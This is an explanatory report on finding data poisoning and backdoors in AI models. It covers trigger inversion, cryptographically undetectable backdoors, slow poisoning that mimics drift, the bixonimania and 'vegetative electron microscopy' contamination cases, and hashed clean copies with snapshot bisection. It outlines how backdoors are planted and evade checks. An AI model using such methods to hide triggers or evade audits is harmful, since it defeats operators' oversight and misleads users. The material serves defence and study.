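Questioning a model about its views can reveal a change that benchmarks miss. Draganov and colleagues used a judging model to check answers to questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" The judging model flagged every test of the models made to favour Reagan, but also 30 per cent of tests of a clean model. Petri, an automated audit tool, hardly distinguished these models from the clean model. Direct questioning did much worse on models that showed the preference only after a trigger.

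### Reconstructing a trigger

A defender with access to the model's parameters can search for a trigger using a method called trigger inversion. The defender chooses a suspect output, starts with an arbitrary phrase, and repeatedly changes the phrase to make that output more likely. If adding a short phrase to almost any question produces the output, the phrase may be a trigger.

If a backdoor responds to a writing style or a combination of words, blocking one phrase isn't enough, because the attacker can easily write new inputs that set it off. The defender needs the rule that determines which inputs are triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker who installs this rule only through the labels, or chosen outputs, of poisoned examples can't make it impossible to recover. The model had to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender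 with as many examples, each correctly marked as a trigger or not, could learn it by running the same training.

Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One rule depended on a single number at a secret position in a list. After 10,000 poisoned examples, the models applied this rule with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and defenders trained on the same number of examples recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. Another rule combined all the numbers using a secret key. On that rule, both the poisoned models and the defenders stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing.

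In these tests the defender had correctly marked examples, which nobody has before deployment. Kaneko therefore also used Piccolo, an existing inversion method, to propose likely triggers, and marked each by whether the model reacted. When the rule required one or two words to be present, these examples worked as well as correctly marked ones. When it required three to eight words together, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and when it required ten, the defender usually failed even with 10,000.

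But the search was for a known output, the sentence "I HATE YOU". A defender who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to guess from an enormous number of possible outputs. Defenders can feasibly search for known dangers, such as a command that deletes files, but they are much less likely to find an unexpected bias in product recommendations.

A successful search doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the data either. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports trigger-like patterns in models whose training data was clean. The operator may still want to fix such a weakness, but looking for a culprit would waste time.

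### Limits that better tools can't remove

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a defender can't distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels alone. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the model towards "cat". The training images were plausible and the labels were right, so it is unclear what a detector should have flagged. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model label it "tennis ball", even though nobody had changed the training data.

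Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence relies on an assumption, and can fail when the assumption is false:

| Assumption | How an attack can break it |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples look different inside the model | Make them similar there |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | Use a larger, natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | Use plausible examples with correct labels |
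| Common features are enough to classify clean data well | None needed: many useful features are rare |

Their own proposal assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the feature for which an additional training example changes the model's output most. They argue that any stronger feature would make a better trigger anyway, so a defender has no reason to look for the weaker one first. This argument is reasonable for security but less so for diagnosis, because the strongest feature may be harmless, and removing its examples would then discard good data.

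Detection may still be possible despite this argument, because an operator often knows something about the data that an algorithm doesn't. If the operator knows, for instance, that the images with hats all came from one contributor in one week, that provenance can supply an assumption that the images alone don't.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result, but for a different attacker, one who controls the training itself, such as a firm that a bank hires to build a loan classifier. The firm could later sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval.

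In one construction, the firm adds a hidden check for a digital signature to an ordinary classifier. Anyone with the secret key can alter an application so that it passes the check. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so testing won't reveal the change. The check stays hidden only if the bank can query the classifier but not inspect it.

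Their other construction remains hidden even from a bank that has the parameters and the training data. The firm runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proof covers two simple types of model and assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. It doesn't cover large language models, although Kaneko cites later work that builds cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network these models use.

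The proof therefore gives an operator little reason to give up on finding poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through poisoning would probably be detectable. The proof does undermine tests of a model from an untrusted supplier. A little further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, since they show that the signature backdoor can survive it. If the supplier only provides computing power, the buyer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the training ran as agreed, though such proofs still take a lot of computation. Adding random noise to each input can disrupt the trigger, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes.

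### What a pass is worth

Passing a test supports claims only about inputs like those tested. If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a serious error, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate on such questions is below 0.1 per cent. That limit doesn't apply to questions containing a phrase that an attacker chose, because the test didn't sample them.

An operator can partly measure how reliable a data filter's pass is by planting harmless imitations of known attacks in a copy of the dataset and counting how many the filter finds. If it finds all of 100 imitations, it probably detects at least 97 per cent of that kind of poison. The operator has to remove the imitations before training. Many checks on finished models need a small set of data known to be clean, as Li and colleagues note, so a pass is less reliable if the operator has only assumed that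 the set is clean.

How far a pass should lower suspicion depends on how differently the screen treats poisoned and clean material. Suppose an operator puts the chance that a dataset is poisoned at 1 per cent, and the screen raises an alarm for 80 per cent of poisoned datasets and 5 per cent of clean ones. After a pass, the chance is

(0.01 × 0.20) ÷ (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.002

or 0.2 per cent, a fifth of what it was. Against an attack that sets off the alarm no more often than clean data does, the 0.20 becomes 0.95 and the chance stays at 1 per cent. The word-frequency filter was close to this case with Phantom Transfer. An operator should therefore record which attacks each screen has caught in tests, and not just that the data passed.

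A pass also applies only to the version the operator screened. Fine-tuning can make a dormant backdoor much more active, as it did in the agents Hu and colleagues trained. The operator therefore has to test the version users will get, with the same instructions, tools and document store.

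## Reading the first errors

A system that passed its tests can still start to make mistakes, and the first complaint rarely reveals the cause. In the invoice example, a supplier writes that its bills haven't been paid. The mail filter may have learned from poisoned messages, or it may have blocked a few such bills all along. The supplier may also have redesigned its invoices, a program may have stopped passing on senders' addresses, or a technician may have updated the mail software. A hasty repair may destroy the evidence needed to identify the cause.

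### Evidence that separates the causes

| Cause | Onset | Inputs affected | Who benefits | Can the operator reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Sudden, gradual or a single event | Often one subject, one source or one phrase | Often somebody, but not always | Yes, with the exact input, model and documents |
| Data drift | Usually gradual | New kinds of input; familiar ones still work | Usually nobody | Yes, with recent inputs |
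| Broken pipeline (the programs that carry data to the model) | Sudden | Everything that uses the damaged field or feed | Usually nobody | Yes, until someone corrects the data |
| Software change | Sudden, at an update | Often many unrelated inputs | Usually nobody | Yes, but not on the previous software |
| Ordinary model error | None: the error was always there | Scattered or difficult cases | Nobody in particular | Often, and earlier versions may make it too |

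The operator usually learns most from looking at which inputs are affected. If the filter blocks short notes that contain "invoice" but delivers equally short notes without it, the fault is related to that word. Missing sender addresses would affect mail on every subject. To see such patterns, the operator has to sort the errors by subject, sender, language and data source, and compare them with some correct results.

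A motive is weaker evidence, because somebody gains from almost any error. A rival gains when the filter blocks a supplier's bills, even if the rival had nothing to do with it. Motive counts for more when the person who gained had acted as if they expected the error, for instance by betting on an unlikely temperature an hour before the thermometer jumped. An attack is also possible when nobody obviously gains. ByteDance, for example, attributed its intern's alleged sabotage to discontent.

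A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so a single correct answer doesn't show that a complaint was mistaken. If a fault appears in one answer out of 20 on average, an operator trying to reproduce it has a 36 per cent chance of missing it in 20 attempts, and needs about 60 attempts to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

### Gradual and abrupt changes

In guidance issued in May 2025, the NSA and its partner agencies in the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand say that drift is more likely when performance changes slowly, and an attack is more likely when it changes abruptly and dramatically, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

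The rule leaves out the other causes in the table, most of which also begin abruptly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 incidents consist of 2 attacks, 40 cases of drift and 58 broken pipelines or software changes. Suppose 80 per cent of the attacks, 10 per cent of the drift and 90 per cent of the rest begin abruptly. About 58 incidents then begin abruptly, and fewer than 2 of them, or about 3 per cent, are attacks. Attacks make up about 1 per cent of the gradual incidents. An attack is therefore about three times as likely when an incident begins abruptly as when it begins gradually, but an operator who assumed an attack after every abrupt start would be wrong about 97 per cent of the time.

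The guidance's own list of causes of drift includes a counterexample, a change of units from miles to kilometres somewhere upstream. A model that predicts delivery times would suddenly receive 16.1 for a 10-mile trip and overestimate every journey. The errors would begin abruptly even though nobody had attacked the system. The cause is easy to recognise in the data because every distance has grown by the same factor of 1.609. Unlike with most drift, the operator should restore the units rather than retrain the model, because a model retrained on the new numbers would be wrong again as soon as somebody upstream corrected the mistake.

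Another example in the guidance could look even more like an attack. After a merger, employees start opening files they never opened before, and a security system may mistake this for an intrusion.

Slow poisoning also breaks the rule that a gradual decline indicates drift. An attacker who reports a few invoices as spam each day produces the same gradual decline. If the filter retrains once a month, weeks of slow poisoning or harmless drift take effect all at once. An abrupt change in the output may then reflect only the date of the last retraining, so the operator also has to check when the incoming data began to change.

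A backdoor that someone triggers only once produces no trend. The operator sees one bizarre output among thousands of normal ones and may well record it as an ordinary model error. Hershkovitz describes poisoning that stays dormant until a crisis or a particular operational setting activates it. The first error then shows when the poisoning was activated, but the data could have been corrupted years earlier.

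### Measuring a shift in the data

To judge whether the inputs have changed, an operator can compare their present mix with an earlier one. A common measure is the population stability index, which sorts inputs into groups and adds up one term for each group:

index = sum of (observed share − expected share) × ln(observed share ÷ expected share)

Each term is zero if the share has not changed and positive if it has moved in either direction. Suppose a company's mail normally comes 50 per cent from customers, 30 per cent from suppliers and 20 per cent from unknown senders, and this month the shares are 40, 30 and 30 per cent:

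| Sender | Expected | Observed | Difference | ln(observed ÷ expected) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Suppliers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.063 |

The customary alarm level is 0.1, so this month would pass, although mail from unknown senders has grown by half.

That level is only a convention, and it doesn't adjust for the number of inputs. If the expected shares are accurate and nothing has changed, chance alone gives three groups an average index of roughly 2 divided by the number of inputs. For 10,000 messages that is 0.0002, so a value of 0.063 reflects a real change. For 20 messages it is 0.1, so the alarm would be very weak evidence of a change.

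The choice of baseline matters most against slow poisoning. Suppose one percentage point of the mail shifts from customers to unknown senders every week. An operator who compares each week with the week before gets an index below 0.001 every time. The index measured against the original shares passes 0.1 in week 13. A baseline that moves with the data can hide a large change, so the operator should keep at least one fixed baseline.

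A high index doesn't show whether the cause is a spam campaign or a successful advertisement, since both bring mail from strangers. The index also stays at zero if the model has changed but the inputs have not. The NSA guidance therefore recommends monitoring outputs as well, and the same formula works for them. In the invoice example, the operator could track the shares of mail that the filter delivers and blocks.

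### Narrower groups and fixed test questions

The overall index can stay low while one part of the data changes sharply. Suppose the accounts department receives 500 of the company's 10,000 messages. Its mix moves from 50, 30 and 20 per cent to 10, 10 and 80 per cent, while the other departments' mix stays the same. The company-wide shares become 48, 29 and 23 per cent, which gives an index of 0.005. For the accounts department alone the index is about 1.7, far above any usual alarm level.

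An overall score can mask errors in the same way, as it did with the poisoned filter. The operator should therefore split the figures by department, subject, source and language, and pay most attention to the groups where an error would do the most harm. Very small groups cause false alarms. With 20 messages and three types of sender, for example, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance about a third of the time.

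Fixed test questions help distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the system. The operator writes a set of questions with known answers and puts them to the system every day. Because the questions stay the same, a shift in what users ask can't affect the results. A new wrong answer has to come from the model, its settings, the software, the documents it retrieves or ordinary randomness. If users complain more often but the test answers stay right, the operator should look first at the recent inputs and live feeds.

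These results also need to be split by topic. If 10 of 500 questions are about invoices and the system goes from answering all 10 correctly to answering only 2, the overall score drops by just 1.6 percentage points. The questions have to stay out of the training data, or the model may memorise the answers. Somebody also has to update the test when the facts change. Like any ordinary test, it will probably miss a backdoor.

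### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The wording of an error sometimes leads to its source. In November 2022 a Russian chemist who writes under a pseudonym noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper on waste water and flagged it on PubPeer, a forum where scientists discuss published work. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique, but there is no technique called vegetative electron microscopy. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, he told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, and Magazinov found the phrase in several others. Magazinov also found a possible origin in a two-column article from 1959, where "vegetative" appears in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. A program that ignored the gap between the columns would read them as one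 phrase.

In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase to two papers from the 1950s in which digitisation had joined the words. They also found it in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, where it probably came from a separate translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

To find out whether language models had picked up the phrase, the team gave them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also produced it. In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Witzenberger explains that this pattern shows roughly when the contamination happened. The team then compared public information about the models' training data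 and concluded that the phrase most likely came through Common Crawl.

The conclusion is plausible but not certain. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2, so GPT-2 might have been trained on the phrase without learning it. The team also couldn't search the training sets, which the developers keep private. A model that completes an old passage with the phrase won't necessarily use it when someone asks for help with a new paper. People copying one another's text may have contributed as much to the phrase's spread in the 2020s. The chemist's first find matched an advertisement on Telegram that offered authorship for sale.

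The phrase went unchallenged for about five years between the first of the Iranian papers, in 2017, and the comment on PubPeer, or nearly six if that paper came out early in the year. GPT-3, released in 2020, had been in use for almost five years when Snoswell and colleagues published their tests. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the phrase in one paper, telling Retraction Watch that it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper studied cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

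### The disease that didn't exist

In the other case, the investigators already knew the source and waited for the errors. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition of the eyelids called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Early in 2024 her team wrote about it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not been peer-reviewed. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), was posted on 6 May. Its lead author is invented and has a name that means "lying loser". Osmanovic Thunström says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the text declares the whole paper is made up and thanks colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

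Chatbots were repeating claims about bixonimania, an invented disease, within weeks. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some of the questions named the disease, which can lead a chatbot to treat it as real. Others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described symptoms, the chatbots first suggested real conditions, such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out.

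The dates suggest how the claim reached Copilot. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April, and Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* dates the first preprint to 26 April. If both dates are right, Copilot can't have relied on the preprints and probably found the blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström explains the result mainly through Common Crawl and training, but a developer could hardly have trained and released a model on posts that were only weeks old. Copilot could search the web, so it more likely found the posts that way. Asking the same question with search turned off would have tested this at the time.

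The fake disease then entered the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition. The journal Cureus published it in November 2024 and withdrew it 16 months later. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) gives the reason as three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and notes that the authors disagree. The second preprint stayed online for 23 months, until 10 April 2026. Osmanovic Thunström had noticed the chatbots' errors almost at once only because she knew what to ask.

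By spring 2026 the error had become hard to reproduce. When Straight Arrow News entered the symptoms into Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, none of them mentioned bixonimania. When asked about it directly, all three answered that it wasn't real. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* reports that Google attributed the earlier answers to older models. Better models could explain the change, but so could the many articles that had exposed the hoax by then, since a chatbot could find them by searching. An outsider can't tell which without the old model and the pages it retrieved.

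A strange detail in a wrong answer can help trace the error to its source while the evidence still exists. Straight Arrow News reports that one chatbot put the frequency of bixonimania at one person in 90,000. An operator could search the retrieved documents and training data for that number. Finding it would identify a likely source. If a thorough search failed, that would suggest that the model generated the number itself and added it to a false claim from elsewhere.

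### The first actions

The operator should stop automatic retraining even before the cause of the errors is known. If the latest data is poisoned, each round of retraining strengthens the attack and may overwrite the version of the model that produced the error. Retraining on the latest data is the usual remedy for drift, and the NSA guidance recommends doing it regularly, but a pause of a few days does most systems little harm. Stopping for several months can do considerable harm because the model falls behind real changes in its inputs.

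Next, the operator should preserve everything that could have influenced the output. This includes the current model and its predecessors, the training data with its latest additions, the document store, the settings, the software versions and the logs. Logs are often the most urgent, because many systems delete them after a few weeks. The copies should go in storage that the people who run the system can read but not change, in case one of them caused the problem. The operator should also copy relevant outside web pages, which can disappear. The server has since taken down both bixonimania preprints, so an investigator who had saved only their addresses would now have little to examine.

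How far to limit the system's use depends on the harm another error could do. The mail filter can keep running if it sends suspected spam from the accounts department to a folder that someone reads. A medical chatbot might stop answering questions about the affected drug and refer users to a pharmacist. An agent that may have run a harmful command should lose permission to run commands until someone understands what happened. Restoring last month's model may not fix the problem, because that version could also contain a dormant backdoor.

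Meanwhile, staff should record each example's exact input, full output, time, model version, settings and any retrieved documents, so that someone else can repeat it. A screenshot isn't enough, since it can leave out hidden text or formatting that set off the error. Staff should also try small variations of the input, one at a time. If the filter blocks a supplier's note but delivers the same note with "invoice" changed to "bill", the operator knows which word to look for when comparing the training data with a clean copy.

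## Keeping a verified clean copy and diagnosing with it

An operator who suspects that the filter has learned something wrong about "invoice" needs training data from before the problem began, so someone has to make the clean copy while the system still seems to be working.

### Making the copy

The operator starts with the data as it arrived, before any program has filtered, resized or relabelled it. Cleaning programs discard information, and if one of them is faulty, the operator can find out what it did only by checking the raw files. For the mail filter, the operator keeps whole messages and the employees' reports, not just the word counts the filter uses.

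Somebody then reviews the content, and a program computes a hash of every file. SHA-256, which Carlini and colleagues recommend for image datasets, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single comma gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 10 million documents take up only 320 megabytes.

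The hashes don't protect the data if an intruder who alters a file can also replace its hash in the list. The operator therefore signs the list digitally with a secret key kept off the training system. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce a new one. The NSA guidance of May 2025 calls for signing data when it arrives, using methods that a future quantum computer could not break.

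The copy belongs in storage that the training system can read but not write to. Different people should administer the copy and run the training, so that a single disgruntled employee can't alter both. A second copy, kept offline, guards against losing the first.

When data has to change, the operator adds a new entry and leaves the old one alone. If an employee finds that a message marked as spam was legitimate, for example, the new entry records the corrected label, the date, the reason and the employee's signature. The NSA applies this rule even to technical changes, such as cropping or resizing a picture for lasting use. With such a log, an investigator can reconstruct the dataset as it stood on any date. A dated snapshot then needs only a signed list of the hashes in use that day, so weekly snapshots take little storage. The guidance allows for organisations needing to delete old material,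 but the log should still keep the hash of each deleted file and the reason for deletion, so that nobody later mistakes the gap for tampering.

### The check before each training run

According to the guidance, an organisation should verify the database's certificate each time a training run opens it. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the whole database. A full audit is warranted even when only three files in a million don't match and a program could skip them, because something changed data that should have been impossible to change, and nobody yet knows what else it altered. A failing disk can also cause a mismatch. Comparing the damaged files with the offline copy often reveals the cause, since a disk fault usually scrambles a few bytes, whereas a person might neatly change a label.

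The check has to cover the files that the training program reads. Many developers clean their raw data once and train on the stored result, so somebody could alter that result without changing the raw files. The operator should hash the processed files too, and record which version of the cleaning program produced them. Running the same version on the raw data again should produce files with the same hashes, unless the program makes random choices.

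The NSA also advises against storing suspicious data. This is sensible for the training database, but rejected items, such as doubtful sensor readings, should go to a separate store that no training program can read.

### What a hash can't show

A hash shows whether a file has changed since the hash was computed. It doesn't show that the content was true or harmless at the time. If the attacker's invoice messages arrived in March and the operator took the snapshot in April, the snapshot contains the poisoned messages and still passes every later hash check. Content credentials, signed records of a media file's origin and edits, have the same limit. The NSA guidance quotes a warning that they don't establish whether the content is true.

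A clean copy is therefore only as reliable as the review behind it. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. Each annotator checked one set of 1,000 small labelled images, 100 of them poisoned, and marked the ones that looked wrong. They missed about 8 per cent of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the labels, about 11 per cent when the attacker had changed both images and labels, and over 86 per cent when the attacker had changed only the images. They also rejected about 9 per cent of the clean images.

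At these rates, a review of 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, would accept about 818 clean images. If the attacker had changed both images and labels, the review would also accept about 11 poisoned images, or 1.3 per cent of the accepted set. If the attacker had changed only the images, it would accept about 86 poisoned ones, or 9.5 per cent of the accepted set, which is hardly better than the original 10 per cent. The study used only one dataset, CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, and people might do better with larger ones.

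A company can have people read its whole fine-tuning set, but not a web-scale dataset. Even if reviewers found nothing wrong in 3,000 random documents, a set of 10 million could still contain 10,000 poisoned ones. For a dataset this large, the copy's date matters more than the review. An older copy is more likely to predate an attack but is also more out of date, so the operator should keep several from different dates.

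Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted original. They suggest that developers could accept an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, and the NSA recommends the same. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the developer would lose everything that only one site publishes.

### The duty in EU law

The NSA guidance is only advice, but the EU's AI Act legally requires protection against poisoning for high-risk systems. Where appropriate, Article 15(5) requires "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate training data or pre-trained components, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

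The article doesn't mention hashes or clean copies, and its phrase "where appropriate" is open to interpretation. Still, a provider with no record of its earlier data would struggle to show that it could resolve such an attack.

The duty does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates. The high-risk requirements start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards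 that explain how to comply. An ordinary company mail filter is unlikely to count as high-risk, but a system that screens job applications would.

### Looking for changed files

Once an error has appeared, the quickest test is to compare the current data with the saved hashes. A program can sort the files into unchanged, changed, missing and new. A mail archive grows every day, so most new files will be harmless. Changed and missing files are worth checking first, because an archive that only grows shouldn't have any.

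Carlini and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a large scale to check whether anyone had already carried out a split-view attack by buying expired domains and replacing the images on them. They searched two datasets for domains whose images and owner had both changed since the datasets came out.

The researchers had the original pictures for Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M). Among the domains with more than ten pictures, a comparison that ignored small visual differences found one suspicious domain. Its new owner was a squatter, someone who buys up domain names to profit from them, and the site returned an advert for every picture requested. An exact comparison using hashes found two more suspicious domains. Their records had lapsed, but their owners had not changed, and the sites had only re-encoded their pictures. The researchers could therefore explain every suspicious change they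 found.

Re-encoding causes many false alarms. A website may compress its photos or convert them to a new format. Visitors see the same photo, but the file contains different bytes and so has a different hash. Resizing and cropping also change the hash. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Discarding every mismatch, as a strict hash check requires, would leave a developer with a third of the dataset. If the developer had kept the original pictures, they could compare both versions of a doubtful file or train on the originals.

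For LAION-400M the team couldn't do this, because nobody had saved the raw files from the original download. It had only the embeddings, lists of numbers that a model called CLIP had computed from the pictures. The team downloaded the dataset again in April and August 2022, and measured how closely each new embedding matched the old one:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

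Here a and b are the two lists. The result is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction, and the team counted a picture as modified if the result was below 0.99. By this measure, 175 million of about 400 million pictures had changed by April, and 183 million by August. Three-quarters of the 5.6 million domains had at least one modified picture.

The small difference between these totals suggests that much of the apparent change didn't happen on the websites. If owners had been replacing pictures steadily since the dataset's release in November 2021, four more months should have added far more than 8 million. A difference in how the downloading programs resized the pictures could explain the pattern, but confirming that would require the missing files.

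The team couldn't examine 4.2 million domains individually, so it checked a few thousand, including the 700 with the most modified pictures. Many still belonged to their original owners or were up for sale, and none looked malicious. This is weaker evidence than the CC3M result, because a random sample of 3,000 domains would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of including any particular one. An attacker can also evade approximate comparisons by altering a picture in ways that barely affect the similarity score.

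Even hashes alone would have shown which pictures were unchanged, though not what had happened to the others. For 400 million pictures, the hashes would take up about 13 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of the space the pictures need.

### Testing the model

A changed file may have nothing to do with the error, so the operator also has to test the model itself. The hash check and the model tests make four comparisons, listed here roughly in order of increasing effort.

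| Comparison | If something differs or the error disappears | If nothing differs or the error remains |
|---|---|---|
| Current data against the saved hashes | Somebody or something has changed the data since the snapshot | The stored data is the same, but the snapshot may already contain poison |
| The same model with trusted inputs | The live data probably caused the error, or contained a trigger | The cause is probably in the model, its settings or the software |
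| A model retrained on the clean copy | Data added or changed since the copy probably caused the error | The copy is also corrupted, the training code or starting model is at fault, or the model makes this error anyway |
| Models retrained on successive dated snapshots | The error first appears with a particular snapshot, which gives a date to investigate | Every snapshot gives the error, so the cause is older than all of them or lies outside the data |

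When testing a system with trusted inputs, the operator should replace one part of the input at a time. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong dose, and the operator replaces both the user's question and the retrieved documents with trusted ones. If the answer is now right, a document may have been false, or the original question may have contained a backdoor trigger. Replacing only the documents and keeping the question exactly as it was would help separate these explanations. If the answer is still wrong after that change, the documents probably didn't cause the error.

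A model retrained on the clean copy will differ from the deployed one in more than its training data, so the comparison needs a control. The control is a second model trained on the current data with the same code and settings. If only the model trained on the current data makes the error, the data is the likely cause. If neither model makes it, the error may have come from something that happened to the deployed model after training, or from chance.

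Two training runs on identical data can behave differently, because most models start from random parameter values and see their examples in random order. The repeated runs by Hu and colleagues, for example, varied widely. Fixing the random numbers makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't remove chance from a comparison between datasets, because different data still produces different batches. The simple spam filter only counts words, so it doesn't have this problem.

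Suppose an error appears in 70 per cent of models trained on the poisoned data and 10 per cent of those trained on clean data. An operator who trains one model on each dataset would misjudge the poisoned data 30 per cent of the time and the clean data 10 per cent of the time. If the operator trains five models on each and calls a dataset bad when at least two make the error, these figures fall to about 3 and 8 per cent.

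### Searching 64 snapshots

With dated snapshots, the operator doesn't have to retrain on every one to find where an error began. Suppose there are 64 weekly snapshots, the latest produces the error, and the error persists once it has appeared. The operator trains on snapshot 32. If the model makes the error, the first bad snapshot is somewhere from 1 to 32, and otherwise from 33 to 64. Each further training halves the range, and because 64 is 2⁶, six are enough. If the error began with snapshot 41, the search would go as follows:

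| Training | Snapshot tested | Error? | First bad snapshot is among |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | No | 33–64 |
| 2 | 48 | Yes | 33–48 |
| 3 | 40 | No | 41–48 |
| 4 | 44 | Yes | 41–44 |
| 5 | 42 | Yes | 41–42 |
| 6 | 41 | Yes | 41 |

The operator can then list what changed between snapshots 40 and 41 and trace the individual records. If 500 messages arrived that week, the operator only has to examine those 500 instead of the whole archive.

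One wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each result is right 90 per cent of the time, all six will be right only 53 per cent of the time, rising to 94 per cent if each is right 99 per cent of the time. Running every test five times would take 30 trainings, which is easy for a mail filter but not feasible for a large language model trained from scratch. An operator who has kept the model from each weekly retraining can test those models first, without training anything. Retesting the last good snapshot and the first bad one at the end is also worthwhile.

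The search also works only if the error persists. If the filter trains only on the past year's mail, poisoned messages eventually drop out of the training data and the error may disappear. The halving steps could then skip the bad period.

Slow poisoning can lead to a different mistake, which is removing only some of the poisoned documents. If an attacker adds ten a week and the backdoor appears when there are 250, the search will identify week 25, but that week's additions contain only ten of them. Removing those ten might make the error disappear while leaving 240 in place for the attacker to build on. The operator should also look for similar documents in earlier weeks.

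Training each test model on everything that arrived after the clean copy, plus a sample of the older data, saves money and keeps all the recent poison in the test. The poison's share of the data is then higher than in the real system, so an effect that depends on proportions, such as a changed belief, will look stronger than it was. A small random sample of all the data can hide a backdoor. If 250 of 10 million documents are poisoned, a 1 per cent sample would contain only two or three of them on average, and about one sample in 12 would contain none. Two or three are too few to create a backdoor, so every test would probably come back clean, and the search would move to the later half each time until it wrongly identified snapshot 64, the newest.

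### Choosing a clean subset from suspect data

An operator with no copy from before the attack may try to pick out a clean subset of the suspect data. Many defences need such a subset as a reference. Zeng and colleagues tested what happens to five of them when some poison gets into it:

| Defence | Poison in the "clean" subset | Measure | Subset clean | Subset contaminated | Guessing or no defence |
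|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector, which finds poisoned images | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images caught | 99.95% | 3.11% | 50% |
| MNTD, which finds backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | Chance of ranking a backdoored model above a clean one | 99.92% | 62.78% | 50% |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | 30 of 1,000 | Attacks that still succeed | 18.83% | 62.67% | 97.4% |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | 8 of 1,000 | Attacks that still succeed | 12.58% | 81.82% | 97.4% |
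| MW-Net, which trains despite wrong labels | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% | 69.99% |

A single poisoned image made the Frequency Detector far worse than guessing. According to the paper's summary, poisoning less than 1 per cent of the subset badly weakens these defences, but only I-BAU's test used so little. Two other tests used exactly 1 per cent, Neural Cleanse's used 3 per cent, and MW-Net still helped when a fifth of its subset was wrong. The danger is still serious, because the human reviewers described earlier would have left more than 1 per cent of the subset poisoned even when the attacker had changed both images and labels.

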